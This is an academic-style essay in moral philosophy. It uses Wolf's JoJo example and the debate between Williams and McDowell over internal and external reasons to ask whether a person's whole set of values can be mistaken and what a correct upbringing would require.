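# Whether a Person's Whole Set of Values Can Be Mistaken, and What a Correct Moral Upbringing Would Require

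## What it means for a whole set of values to be mistaken

A person's values are the things they care about and think worth caring about, along with the order of importance among them. People plainly go wrong about particular values. For example, a man may treasure a friendship for years and then learn that the friend was swindling him. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's values can be wrong as a whole, so that someone could reason well, know the facts, think hard about how to live, and still care about the wrong things. The question belongs to both metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true, and the theory of reasons for action. It also bears on upbringing, which moral philosophers have discussed since Aristotle, because people get many of their values from those who raise them.

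Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) gives a much-discussed example. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends the working day at his father's side and comes to admire what he sees. As an adult, JoJo has people jailed, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this. He does what he wants, is glad to want it, and firmly answers yes when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person. Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for his actions because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong, an ability she considers part of the sanity that responsibility requires.

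In reaching her verdict, she assumes that JoJo's values are mistaken. Most readers will agree, but it is harder to say what the mistake is.

### Three faults a set of values can have

Values can rest on false beliefs. The man with the swindling friend valued a loyalty that did not exist, and learning the truth corrected him. JoJo might be making the same kind of mistake. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), David Faraci and David Shoemaker imagine two thoughts he could have while he injures peasants. He could think that such people learn in no other way, or that injuring them expresses a power suited to his station. The first is a factual belief that evidence could refute, so if all of JoJo's cruelty depended on it, he would need only better information. The second predicts nothing, so no observation will change his mind about it.

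Values can also be inconsistent. Someone who ranks wealth above honour, honour above comfort and comfort above wealth has a circular ranking, and can recognise the problem without appealing to anyone else's values. Philippa Foot argues in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that a man can, without contradiction, want others not to do to him what he proposes to do to them. On this view, JoJo is not inconsistent merely because he does to others what he would hate to suffer. He would contradict himself only if he had also accepted some principle of equal treatment, which he has not.

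Now suppose that JoJo has neither fault. He knows exactly what torture does to people, his preferences are consistent, and he still answers yes. If he is mistaken, he is wrong despite being informed and consistent, and this is the only one of the three faults that philosophers disagree about. Faraci and Shoemaker explain how much it differs from ordinary moral ignorance. Most people who give offence unknowingly already accept that showing ill will is wrong. They don't realise that a particular remark or gesture shows it, and they apologise when someone points this out. JoJo knows that he is showing ill will but doesn't know that it is wrong.

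Value realists can say that JoJo has missed something, because they think some things are worth valuing whatever anyone's attitudes are, even after reflection. Constructivists think the truth about value is determined by what follows from a valuer's own standpoint, so they must either find a hidden false belief or contradiction in JoJo's outlook or concede that he is making no mistake about value. Faraci and Shoemaker object that Wolf relies too heavily on realism, because she treats JoJo as unable to recognise moral facts that sane people recognise much as they recognise physical ones.

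### Three senses of "as a whole"

A person is in total error when their values are mistaken as a whole, not only in one or a few places. This could mean that every value is wrong, that everything the person values has some worth but is ranked in the wrong order, or that a whole range of values is missing.

Suppose a man prizes honour, loyalty and human life. He has insulted a neighbouring family, and the two sides are ready to fight. A public apology would end the matter, but he refuses because he would lose some honour. He would refuse whether ten people or ten thousand were going to die. If *h* is the loss of honour in one apology, then for every number *n*, he prefers *n* deaths to *h*. When two courses of action leave his honour equally intact, he picks the one that is more loyal to his friends, and if they are equally loyal, the one with fewer deaths. He ranks his options the way a dictionary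 orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

This man can name the people who will die, so he is not ignorant of the consequences. His ranking is not circular, and he makes no exception for himself, since he would give up his own life on the same terms. Honour, loyalty and life are all worth something, so a critic who examined his values one at a time would find none to reject. If he is wrong, he is wrong about how they compare. This could be called a single mistake, and he may be an excellent neighbour when nobody's honour is at stake, but it determines his choice whenever honour conflicts with saving lives, however many lives there are.

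Unlike the man of honour, JoJo has no concern for the people he hurts. Not all his values are wrong, since he loves and admires his father, and love for a parent is worth something even when the parent deserves no admiration. But he is out of reach of an argument that could persuade the man of honour, who already cares about lives. A critic can describe the dead to the man of honour and ask whether one apology is really worse, but JoJo has no such concern for a critic to appeal to.

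A person whose values are all mistaken is the hardest of these people to imagine, because he would care about nothing worth caring about, not even his own health or companionship. Even if no such person could exist, that would not affect the cases of JoJo and the man of honour.

### Wrong values, irrationality, reasons and blame

People who hear about JoJo may make four separate charges at once: that his values are terrible, that he must be irrational, that he had every reason to stop, and that he is to blame.

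A person can be irrational with excellent values. Foot mentions someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher and so should get up and work, even on a morning when he doesn't care about being one. If he stays in bed, he defeats his own purpose, which is what Foot means by acting irrationally. JoJo is the opposite case, because his cruelty frustrates none of his ends. Foot wrote that the man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", and she added that he need not be irrational either. She has in mind procedural rationality, which requires thinking well from wherever one starts but doesn't require any particular ends. Other philosophers require more of a rational person, and on their accounts JoJo may be irrational.

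A person can also have a reason to act otherwise without being guilty of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) takes an example from Judith Thomson. You come home and flip the light switch, and through a freak coincidence this causes a flash of lightning in your neighbour's house that burns him badly. The fact that he will be burned seems to be a strong reason not to flip the switch. Yet you could not have foreseen it, and nobody would call you wicked, irrational or blameworthy. Some philosophers deny that a fact you don't know can bear on what you ought to do. Others distinguish what you ought to do given all the facts from what you ought to do given what you know or believe, and tie rationality and culpability to the second.

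Wolf's treatment of JoJo separates deserving blame from having bad values. Paul Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, traces this to an asymmetry in her theory. She thinks people deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise, but can deserve praise for doing right even if they could not have done wrong. JoJo cannot correct the values his father gave him, so on her view he acts badly without deserving blame. Russell also reports a reply from Gary Watson, who distinguishes holding a person to account from finding a fault in him that his actions express. JoJo's cruelty expresses a fault in him even if it would be unfair to hold him to account for it. Watson calls this a kind of responsibility, though it comes close to just saying that JoJo has bad values.

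Wolf expected ordinary intuition to side with her, and Faraci and Shoemaker tested this. They gave students at Bowling Green State University one of three stories and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 to 7, with thirty answers for each story. When the story didn't describe JoJo's childhood, he scored 5.8 on average. In Wolf's version, where the dictator raises him in a country with no outside contact, he scored 4.77, and no student found him wholly blameless. In the third version, JoJo spends a year abroad at 21, learns that other rulers treat their subjects with respect, then comes home and carries on as before. He scored 4.93, which does not differ significantly from 4.77. So a terrible upbringing lowered the blame without removing it, and meeting better values made little difference. Faraci and Shoemaker admit that the samples were small, and they asked only about blame,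 not about whether JoJo had a reason to stop.

### Reasons, internal and external

Answering that question requires distinguishing two senses of the word "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not the person notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration the person acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. If she introduces it because her husband's firm sells low-sugar drinks, the firm's profit is her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason for a minister to introduce the tax. JoJo has motivating reasons for what he does, and the dispute is about his normative reasons.

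Reasons internalists think that a person has a normative reason to do something only if it is suitably connected to their motivations. Bernard Williams defends the best-known version, writing in *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* that "there are only internal reasons for action". He calls all of a person's desires, loyalties, projects, and dispositions to evaluate and feel their motivational set. On his view, the person has a reason to act only if a sound deliberative route, meaning good practical reasoning free of factual error, leads from that set to the action. A person can therefore have a reason to do something they feel no urge to do. A man about to drink petrol that he believes is gin has a reason to put the glass down, because he would want to if he knew what was in it.

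Reasons externalists deny that every reason needs such a connection. They can agree that reasons usually move people, and explain this by desires or dispositions that some people have and others lack.

The labels cover a family of views, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists several conditions under which different philosophers say a reason must be able to move someone: full information, faultless deliberation, practical rationality, and ideal virtue. The choice matters for JoJo because a perfectly virtuous version of him would recoil from torture, so if ideal virtue is the test, he has a reason to stop, whatever he now wants. But that test depends so little on his own motivations that many philosophers count the view as externalist. From here on, "internalism" means Williams's version unless otherwise noted.

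### Three claims that cannot all be true

The encyclopedia's entry on internal and external reasons sets out a conflict among three claims, each of which has attracted many philosophers:

- *Reasons depend on desires.* There is a reason for someone to do something only if he or she has some desire that doing it would serve. Philosophers call this the Humean theory of reasons, although it is doubtful that David Hume held it.
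- *Moral wrongness implies a reason.* If an act is wrong for someone, there is a reason for that person not to do it. The usual name is moral rationalism.
- *Some acts are wrong whatever one desires.* The entry calls this moral absolutism.

Suppose that JoJo has no desire that sparing his victims would serve. If some acts are wrong whatever one desires, and torturing them is one of those acts, then it is wrong for him. If there is always a reason for a person not to do what is wrong for him, then there is a reason for JoJo not to torture them. But if there is a reason for a person to do something only when it would serve one of his desires, then there is no such reason for JoJo. These three claims can't all be true, although any two of them are consistent.

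Some philosophers give up the claim that certain acts are wrong whatever one desires. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman hold that moral duties vary with what people are like, so torture may be wrong for most people but not for JoJo. Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce go further and hold that moral claims are systematically false, because they presuppose reasons independent of anyone's motivations and no such reasons exist. On either view, we can no longer say that JoJo does wrong no matter what he wants, which is what most people were surest of when they heard the story.

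In 1972, Foot gave up the idea that if an act is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it. She compared morality with etiquette, which requires an invitation in the third person to be answered in the third person. The rule applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense, yet he may be right that he has no reason to follow it. Foot argued that moral rules don't automatically supply reasons either. On her view, we can still call JoJo a villain, but we can no longer tell him that he has a reason to stop. She thought morality would survive this because many people care about suffering, liberty and justice, and will work hard for these causes. That is a fair point about decent people, but it doesn't help JoJo's prisoners, because he doesn't share those concerns.

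There is an argument for the link she rejects between blame and reasons. According to Thomas Nagel and Michael Smith, to blame a wrongdoer is partly to judge that he had reason to act differently. But people who ignore good reasons out of mere foolishness get pity or scorn rather than blame, so blame must require something more, and that further condition might be enough on its own. Nomy Arpaly's work suggests that the condition could be that the act comes from a character lacking certain concerns. If Arpaly is right, JoJo could be to blame for acts he had no reason to avoid.

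Foot later revised her position on whether moral judgements necessarily supply reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) records. In her later essay *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?*, she traces her old difficulty to her assumption that reasons must rest on an agent's desires. A forum thread called *Furthering Philippa Foot* reproduces the passage.

The remaining option is to drop that assumption. Many philosophers prefer this because it preserves both claims about morality. JoJo does wrong, and he has a reason to stop, though he may never be able to recognise it. But they must then explain what makes this a reason *for him*, when he could deliberate without error for the rest of his life and never arrive at it. Williams challenges exactly this claim, arguing that reasons depend on a person's motivations.

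The three claims, as stated, are consistent in the case of the man of honour. He wants people to live, so apologising would serve one of his desires, and he has *a* reason to apologise even if all reasons depend on desires. But if a reason is only as strong as the desire behind it, his reason to apologise is always outweighed. The three claims then conflict if wrongness implies that the reasons against an act are stronger than the reasons for it.

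Smith and Christine Korsgaard try to keep reasons tied to motivation without letting them vary from person to person. Smith proposes that people's reasons depend on what they would desire if they had full information and had resolved the conflicts among their desires. He is optimistic that everyone would then converge on the same desires, whatever desires they started with. If so, JoJo has the same reasons as everyone else. Joyce accepts Smith's test but denies that everyone would converge, because he thinks that where people end up depends on the desires they start with. The JoJo who spent a year abroad saw how other rulers behave and went home unmoved, and Smith would have to say that he had not yet thought it through.

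## Williams's argument that reasons depend on a person's motivations

Williams first set out his argument in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), which he reprinted in a 1981 collection of his papers. He distinguishes two interpretations of sentences such as "There is a reason for Owen to join the army". On the internal interpretation, the sentence is true only if Owen has a suitable motive, while the external interpretation doesn't require one. Williams develops the internal interpretation as far as he can, then argues that such sentences are never true on the external one. If he is right, JoJo may have no reason to stop torturing people, however terrible the torture is.

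### Building up the internal account

Williams starts from a simple version of the Humean theory, on which a person has a reason to act whenever, and only when, acting would serve one of their desires. He calls this the sub-Humean model. He improves it step by step and arrives at four propositions. Here A is any person and φ stands for any verb of action:

- If A's motivational set contains nothing suitable, A has no internal reason to φ.
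- A motivation gives A no reason to φ if it depends on a false belief, or if A is wrong to think that φ-ing would serve it.
- A can believe in an internal reason that doesn't exist, and can fail to know about one that does.
- A can discover internal reasons by deliberating.

Williams draws the rule about false beliefs from the example of a man who mistakes petrol for gin. The man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. It would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol. But if he does drink it, we can explain that he wanted gin and thought this was gin, and the explanation would have the same form if the bottle held gin. Someone who cared only about explaining behaviour might therefore say that he has a reason to drink it. Williams refuses to say so, because he wants an account of reasons to cover what is rational for a person as well as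 what explains their behaviour. The example also shows why the rule has two parts. If the man wants to drink what is in this bottle, his desire rests on a false belief. If he wants gin, his desire is sound, but he is wrong to think this drink will satisfy it.

People can also have internal reasons they don't know about, because they don't know some fact or some motivation of their own. Williams holds that an unknown fact gives someone a reason only if it bears on the action fairly closely and immediately. Otherwise, we should say only that the person would have a reason if they knew the fact. Williams also holds that an unconscious desire gives someone a reason only if the action could be the answer to a question about what to do that takes the desire into account. If a man keeps dropping his brother's plates out of unconscious resentment, the resentment explains the breakages, but it need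 not give him a reason to break anything.

Deliberation includes much more than finding means to ends. A person can look for the cheapest or most pleasant way of getting what they want, or work out how to order two things so that both get done. If they can't do both, they can ask which matters more to them. Someone who wants an entertaining evening can decide what would make it entertaining.

Williams also counts imagination as part of deliberation. A person who favours some change may lose the desire for it after picturing in detail what it would be like. Imagination can also create new desires. A person's motivational set therefore changes as they think. Williams stresses that the set need not be selfish to begin with.

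Williams accepts that a person can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to do it. The man of honour has a reason to apologise, but his reasons not to are stronger unless imagining the deaths more vividly would change how he ranks honour and human life.

People who don't want what they need are a hard case for Williams's account. Suppose a patient needs a medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health. Most of us would still say he has a reason to take it. Williams thinks we often say this because we suspect that at some level he must want to be well, in which case we are still claiming that he has an internal reason. But if the patient really has no such interest, this isn't due to a false belief, and he couldn't reach the interest by deliberating from his other motives, Williams accepts that he has no internal reason to take the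 medicine.

He adds that these are strong assumptions and that we seldom know they are true. The same caution applies to JoJo, who has watched torture for years but may never have imagined it from the victim's side. If doing so would change what he wants, he already has an internal reason to stop. The difficult case is a JoJo whose desires would stay the same however fully he imagined it.

### Owen Wingrave and the case against external reasons

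Someone who stops assuming that the patient must want to be well, but still insists that he has a reason to take the medicine, is making an external claim. Williams takes his main example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would not withdraw the claim if they learned that nothing in his motivational set leads him toward enlisting.

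Williams's argument that they are wrong runs roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for action, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
2. Nothing can explain a person's intentional action except something that motivates them to do it.
3. An external reason to enlist would exist even while Owen had no motive to enlist, so it could never explain his enlisting by itself. The missing link would seem to be his believing that he has the reason.
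4. If Owen comes to believe that family honour is a reason for him to enlist, he acquires a motive to enlist.
5. Externalists want him to acquire this motive *because* he comes to believe in the reason, and to believe in it because he is considering the matter correctly.
6. So an external reason claim implies that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to enlist, whatever motives he started with.
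7. But he has no motive from which to deliberate to this new one. If he had, an internal reason claim would have been true of him all along.

Williams concludes that external reason claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. He requires Owen to consider the matter correctly because the family might otherwise win him over with a moving speech. Owen would have the belief and the motive, but the speech would not have shown that the belief was true.

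An externalist could reply that rational people are generally disposed to do whatever they believe they have reason to do. Owen would then need no prior interest in soldiering, because this disposition would move him as soon as he believed he had a reason to enlist. Williams answers that the problem remains, because Owen's readiness to act on the belief doesn't explain what he would be believing or how it could be true.

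The example suits Williams because most readers will side with Owen and welcome the conclusion that he has no reason to enlist. An externalist can agree about Owen, since believing in some external reasons doesn't require believing in this one. Williams expects this response and points out that the Wingraves presumably mean the same thing as an externalist when they say someone has a reason, and that they almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would make Owen want to be a soldier.

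Williams thinks it can still be sensible to call someone cruel, selfish or inconsiderate. He objects when a critic puts the complaint in terms of reasons and so implies that the person is irrational. If the critic admits that nothing in the person's motivations supports the claim, Williams calls the suggestion of irrationality "bluff".

### Whether "can motivate" changes its meaning

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, collects the ways in which other philosophers have understood the argument. Most of them give it the following form, where R is some consideration, such as the fact that a glass contains gin:

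- R is a reason for A to φ only if believing R can motivate A to φ.
- Believing R can motivate A to φ only if something in A's motivational set could bring this about.
- If R is an external reason for A to φ, nothing in A's motivational set could bring this about.
- Therefore there are no external reasons.

The difficulty is that "can" is ambiguous. It might mean that believing R would motivate A if A were ideally rational. Many philosophers consider it a platitude that reasons can motivate people in this sense. But then A's present motivations may not set the limit, because an ideally rational A might have concerns that the actual A lacks. JoJo might be irrational precisely because he has no concern for other people. Alternatively, "can" might mean that believing R would motivate A after sound deliberation from A's present motivations. Those motivations then more plausibly set the limit,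 but externalists deny that all reasons can motivate people in this sense. The argument is valid only if "can" has the same meaning throughout, and an externalist can reject one of the premises on either meaning.

In *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, Cohon (1986) finds a similar ambiguity in the claim that only something that motivates a person can explain their intentional action. The claim is hard to deny if "something that motivates" means whatever got the person to act. But Williams needs the phrase to mean an element of the person's motivational set that the action serves, and Cohon argues that the claim is then probably false. She describes a man who packs himself a lunch out of habit, forgetting that he plans to eat in a restaurant the next day. Another man votes for a candidate because of his powerful personality, although he believes that the other candidate would do the job better.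 Both men act intentionally, and we can explain their actions without finding any aim that the actions serve.

These cases are weaker objections than they seem, because neither man is clearly acting *for a reason*. Habit explains why the man made a sandwich, but he would not offer it as a consideration in favour of making one. Williams could restrict his claim to actions that people do for reasons. Cohon also charges that the claim assumes what Williams is trying to prove. If a reason must be able to explain action, and only existing motivations can explain action, then Williams has excluded external reasons before he considers deliberation. His best defence is that he allows a new belief to supply the missing motive, so his case depends on whether Owen could rationally come to hold that belief.

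In 1986 Christine Korsgaard challenged Williams's assumptions about what practical reason can do. As Finlay explains, she distinguishes the doubt that reason alone can motivate anyone from the doubt that any rational principles govern which motives to have. She argues that Williams's doubt about motivation depends on the doubt about principles. If a rational principle requires concern for other people, then being rational includes being able to be motivated by that principle, and this capacity belongs to a rational person's motivational set. Williams can rule this out only by assuming that rationality is purely procedural, which many of his opponents deny.

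Williams later wrote that he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard on this point. If everyone has a capacity for practical reason, and using it properly would lead them all to care about something, then they all have an internal reason to pursue it. He even counted Kant as someone who believes only in internal reasons. So internalism alone doesn't imply that JoJo has no reason to stop. To reach that conclusion, an internalist must also claim that no principle of reason would lead him to care about his victims, and whether any such principle exists is a separate dispute. John McDowell makes a different objection, that people may come to see what they have reason to do through something more like conversion than reasoning.

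### Finlay's alternative reading

Finlay thinks the usual version of the argument is too weak to be what Williams meant. Williams knew about many of the objections and stood by his argument for more than twenty years. Finlay proposes instead that Williams started from a view about what the word "reason" means.

The view descends from Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that when we give someone's reason for acting, we explain the action by their desires and beliefs. The example of the man who mistakes petrol for gin shows that this is not enough to account for normative reasons, because his desire and belief would explain his drinking even though he has no good reason to drink. On Finlay's reading, Williams solves this problem by taking "R is a reason for A to φ" to mean that R explains why A *would* be motivated to φ if A deliberated soundly. If the glass does contain gin, that fact is a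 reason for the man to drink from it because it explains why he would want to do so after sound deliberation.

According to the case against external reasons, such a reason would have to explain why Owen would want to enlist after sound deliberation, without appealing to any facts about his psychology. But we can't explain what a person would want without mentioning at least their dispositions. Owen also couldn't have good grounds for believing that he had such a reason. Even if he would act on the belief once he had it, the same would be true of a belief that he had a reason to do anything else. Finlay compares the externalist to Baron Münchhausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

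On this reading, Williams doesn't rely on a theory of what ideally rational people are like. But he does need to say why a reason should be defined as something that explains what A would do if A deliberated soundly, rather than what A would do if A cared about morality. Finlay finds the answer in Williams's later papers. Anyone who deliberates can be expected to want the facts and to want to reason correctly. But an amoralist, who doesn't care about morality, will feel no pressure to behave better when told she would if she cared.

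The argument depends on its definition of a reason, and there are other ways to connect reasons with explanation. Finlay and Mark Schroeder's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on internal and external reasons describes a common view that someone acts for a reason when they act on something they *take* to be a normative reason. This doesn't imply that normative reasons depend on motives. Finlay prefers the view that a reason explains why an action would be good in some respect. A prisoner's agony could then be a reason for JoJo to stop even if it would never move him. Williams challenges externalists to say what they mean by a reason, and Finlay's view is at least an intelligible answer.

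### Reasons that disappear when a person thinks clearly

Williams ties a person's reasons to what they would want if they thought better. This can cause trouble, because the improvement may remove the circumstances that gave the person the reason. Philosophers call the mistake of overlooking this the conditional fallacy. A standard example is a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. If he were calm, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. In his anger he would probably hit the man with his racket, so he has good reason to leave the court, which he would not have if he were calm.

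Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* discusses two similar cases. In Robert Johnson's example, a man is convinced that he is James Bond. The delusion gives him an excellent reason to see a psychiatrist, but he could not act for this reason while remaining convinced. In Mark Schroeder's example, Nate loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. A party is waiting for him in the living room, which seems to be a reason for him to go in, but telling him about it would spoil the surprise and remove the reason.

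Internalists can resist these examples. People sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs, so perhaps the man could believe that he is James Bond and also recognise that he is deluded. Kieran Setiya's work suggests that Nate has a reason to be glad if he goes into the living room, but no reason to go. Hille Paakkunainen points out that Nate could do what he supposedly has decisive reason to do only by accident, however wise and well informed he was. She doubts that what people ought to do could be out of reach in this way. Brunero defends the examples by arguing that what someone ought to do depends on their reasons for action, and that intuitively Nate ought to go into the living room, so he must have a reason to go and not just a reason to be glad.

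Another response is to ask what a more rational version of the person would advise the actual person to do. The calm version of the squash player would advise the angry one to leave. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert defends this "advisor model" against objections from Johnson and David Sobel. She argues that the advice depends so much on the actual person's psychology that it can give them only internal reasons.

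Even if no such repair succeeds, the examples don't help externalists much. Nate's reason to go into the living room may be one that sound deliberation would never reveal to him, but it still depends on his love of surprise parties. To show that JoJo has a reason to spare his prisoners, an externalist needs a reason that doesn't depend on anything JoJo cares about.

### The cruel husband and how blame works

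In a later example, Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly and has no motivation that would lead him, through sound deliberation, to be nicer to her. This is a harder case for internalists than Owen's, because hardly anyone will take the husband's side. It seems obvious that his wife's needs give him a reason to treat her better, but Williams has to deny this. Williams can still call the husband cruel and say that things would be much better if he changed.

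Blaming the husband is harder to make sense of if blame implies that he had a reason to act differently, because on Williams's account he had none. In a 1989 paper, Williams proposes that blame can work *proleptically*. Roughly, treating a person as already having a reason can help to give them one. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, describes the process, drawing on Miranda Fricker's development of Williams's idea. Suppose the husband does not care about his wife but wants a friend's respect, and the friend tells him that he has every reason to be kinder. Seeing what the friend expects, he may acquire a motive to be kind, because he wants that respect. If he does, he then has a reason to be kind, although he had none when the friend said so.

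This explains why it can be worth telling people they have reasons that, on Williams's account, they don't yet have. But it doesn't make the blame accurate. If the husband acquires the reason today, he still didn't have it yesterday, when he was cruel. The process also requires an existing motive, such as a wish for the critic's respect. But JoJo admires his father, who would think less of him for showing mercy.

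Bagley, in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, notes that the same person may be able to deliberate soundly in several ways, each giving the same considerations different weights. It may then be indeterminate how far the considerations they neglected were reasons for them. Someone who blames such a person may be pushing them towards a conclusion they could have reached anyway, which is less puzzling than creating a reason from nothing. But this doesn't apply to the husband, because Williams stipulates that no sound deliberation would lead him to be kinder.

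### Reasons as what an ideal advisor could say

In 2014 Kate Manne argued for internalism by starting from the way people reason with each other. As Brunero explains it, Manne asks us to imagine a person's ideal advisor, who knows all the facts, reasons well, means well and is the person best able to get through to her. On this view, a reason for someone to do something is a consideration that this advisor would be apt to mention in its favour while reasoning with her about what to do.

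Manne then uses P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating someone as entitled to make her own decisions and treating her as an object to manage, cure or work around. Reasoning with someone involves treating her as entitled to decide. Manne argues that we stop doing this if we keep urging her to do something we know she would never want to do, however long we talked. The ideal advisor knows in advance what will fail to persuade her and won't mention it, so it is not a reason for her. If recognising a reason also always involves some motivation, then people have reasons to do only what they would be motivated to do after such a conversation. In one way this is stricter than Williams's condition, because a consideration might pass his test and still fail to persuade the person in conversation.

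Manne thinks we should define reasons by their role in practices such as giving advice, so she denies that someone can have a reason that there would never be any point in offering to them. A natural objection is that a claim can be true even if there is no point in making it. The husband's advisor might keep quiet about his wife's needs because she knows he won't listen, even though those needs are a reason for him to be kind. Brunero concedes that this objection begs the question against Manne, so he makes two more.

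One objection is that the account gives the wrong result for beliefs. Propaganda can make someone so dogmatic that even an ideal advisor could not get her to accept the evidence. If Manne's condition applied to beliefs, she would have no reason to believe what the evidence supports. Brunero thinks she does have a reason, and that brainwashing is bad largely because it makes people insensitive to such reasons.

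Brunero also points out that we reason *about* people as well as with them. Two friends might discuss the pros and cons of a third, Bernie, going to UCLA. They seem to be listing reasons, and they don't have to leave one out because it would never persuade Bernie. Brunero compares Manne to someone who watches only National League baseball, where pitchers had to bat, and concludes that nobody can pitch without a place in the batting order. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, offers two counterexamples to Manne's conclusion and traces the error to Manne's attempt to define reasons by their role in a practice.

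The comparison with brainwashing matters more for JoJo, whose upbringing left him unable to respond to considerations that move other people. But it depends on how similar reasons for action are to reasons for belief. Reliable testimony that a film ends tragically gives you a reason to believe it, even if you don't want to know the ending. It is less clear what could serve as evidence when someone is deciding what to care about.

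Alan Goldman uses the same comparison to defend internalism. Beliefs aim at truth, and evidence gives us reasons for belief because it indicates what is true. Goldman claims that actions aim at satisfying the desires that prompt them, so reasons for action indicate ways to satisfy those desires. Brunero replies with an example from his own life. He once kicked his garage door out of frustration, hurting his foot and denting the door. The kick satisfied the desire that prompted it, so by Goldman's standard it was a complete success, yet Brunero had more reason to walk away. Goldman could say that the kick frustrated Brunero's deeper desires, but that would change the aim of action to satisfying one's desires as far as possible, and it is doubtful that every action has this aim.

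Manne's earlier work suggests why internalists might be less troubled by these cases than their critics are. In her doctoral thesis, *Not by Reasons Alone*, Manne (2011) denies that practical reason is the only ethical notion we need. If she is right, we can condemn the husband without first showing that he has a reason to change.

### What internalism is meant to explain

T. M. Scanlon and many others read Williams as making a normative claim that people could use when they deliberate. On this reading, before I count something as a reason, I should check whether it is suitably connected to my motivations. Queloz argues that Williams cannot have meant this, given what he wrote elsewhere. A woman who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration thinks that this gives her reasons regardless of what she wants. It would be strange for her to support the belief by saying that she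 cares about equality. Williams also criticised what he called moral self-indulgence, in which people act on a conception of themselves as having certain moral motives.

Queloz therefore distinguishes what makes it true that someone has a reason from how that reason appears in their own thinking. The woman has reasons to treat people equally only because of her motivations, but when she deliberates, she thinks about the people and need not think about her motivations. Queloz compares motivations to eyes, which we need in order to see but which don't appear in our own field of vision. He takes internalism to be a way of making sense of people from what Williams called the ethnographic stance, from which we can understand an outlook sympathetically without sharing it.

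The woman might still lose confidence in her convictions if she accepts the explanation. According to Queloz, Williams came to distinguish explanations that weaken a conviction from those that strengthen it, and internalism need not weaken hers. But an observer could explain JoJo's outlook from the same stance, and understanding why torture makes sense to him would not show that he was wrong to value it.

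At the end of his 1979 paper, Williams asks whether it is rational for a society to bring people up with unselfish motives such as a sense of fairness. He answers that it is, so far as the question makes sense, and that we have reason to encourage these motives, for example because we have them ourselves. By the same reasoning, JoJo's father, the dictator, had a reason to bring up a cruel son. If nothing in the father's own motivational set counted against this upbringing, Williams could call it monstrous but could not say that the father had a reason to raise JoJo differently.

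## McDowell's view that upbringing opens a person's eyes to reasons

Unlike Williams, John McDowell can say that JoJo and his father both had reasons to act differently, even if neither could recognise those reasons. In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), a reply to Williams, he argues that sound reasoning can't always lead people to the reasons they have, because recognising some reasons takes the right upbringing.

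### The step that McDowell rejects

McDowell agrees with Williams that someone who comes to believe in an external reason has discovered it only if he is considering the matter correctly. But McDowell denies that the person must have reached the belief by deliberating correctly, because people can start to think correctly about something without having reasoned their way there. He calls this change "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly". Williams's objection that the person had no motive from which to deliberate therefore no longer applies.

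Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, illustrates his view with a wallet that a passer-by has dropped. Suppose the man who finds it thinks only of the money. He knows that the owner will be upset but doesn't care, and nothing else he wants would lead him, through sound deliberation, to give it back. Williams would say that he has no reason to return it. McDowell's account of the case would go like this:

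1. The wallet belongs to someone else, which is a reason to return it whether or not the finder sees it as one.
2. A person with a proper upbringing would see it as one.
3. The finder had no such upbringing, and no argument from his present motives will make up for it.
4. Something other than argument might still change him. McDowell thinks it could take "something like a conversion".
5. After the change, the finder would want to return the wallet because he saw the reason to, so the reason could explain what he did.

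The last step meets Williams's demand that a reason be able to explain action. But the first step is an assumption, so the account shows at most that Williams has not ruled out external reasons. In *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* (2019), Faulkner points out that Owen Wingrave, who hates military life, could also be converted to his family's view of it, and that this wouldn't imply the family was right. McDowell therefore needs further grounds for saying that the converted person sees the matter correctly.

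McDowell compares moral education with learning to appreciate twelve-tone music, which Arnold Schoenberg and his followers built from fixed orderings of all twelve notes instead of writing in a key. A listener who grew up with ordinary tunes may hear only noise. He isn't reasoning badly, and no argument from his present tastes could make him enjoy the music. But repeated listening with a good teacher might change how it sounds to him and let him notice patterns that were there all along. The comparison makes it easier to believe that training can reveal something real. It helps less in deciding whether he had a reason to get the training, since someone who never listens to Schoenberg seems only to have missed a pleasure.

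McDowell doesn't call the finder irrational. Wallace (1991) reports in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle* that McDowell agrees with Williams that it is "bluff" to say that everyone indifferent to morality must be irrational. McDowell disagrees with Williams only about whether such people have reasons to act differently.

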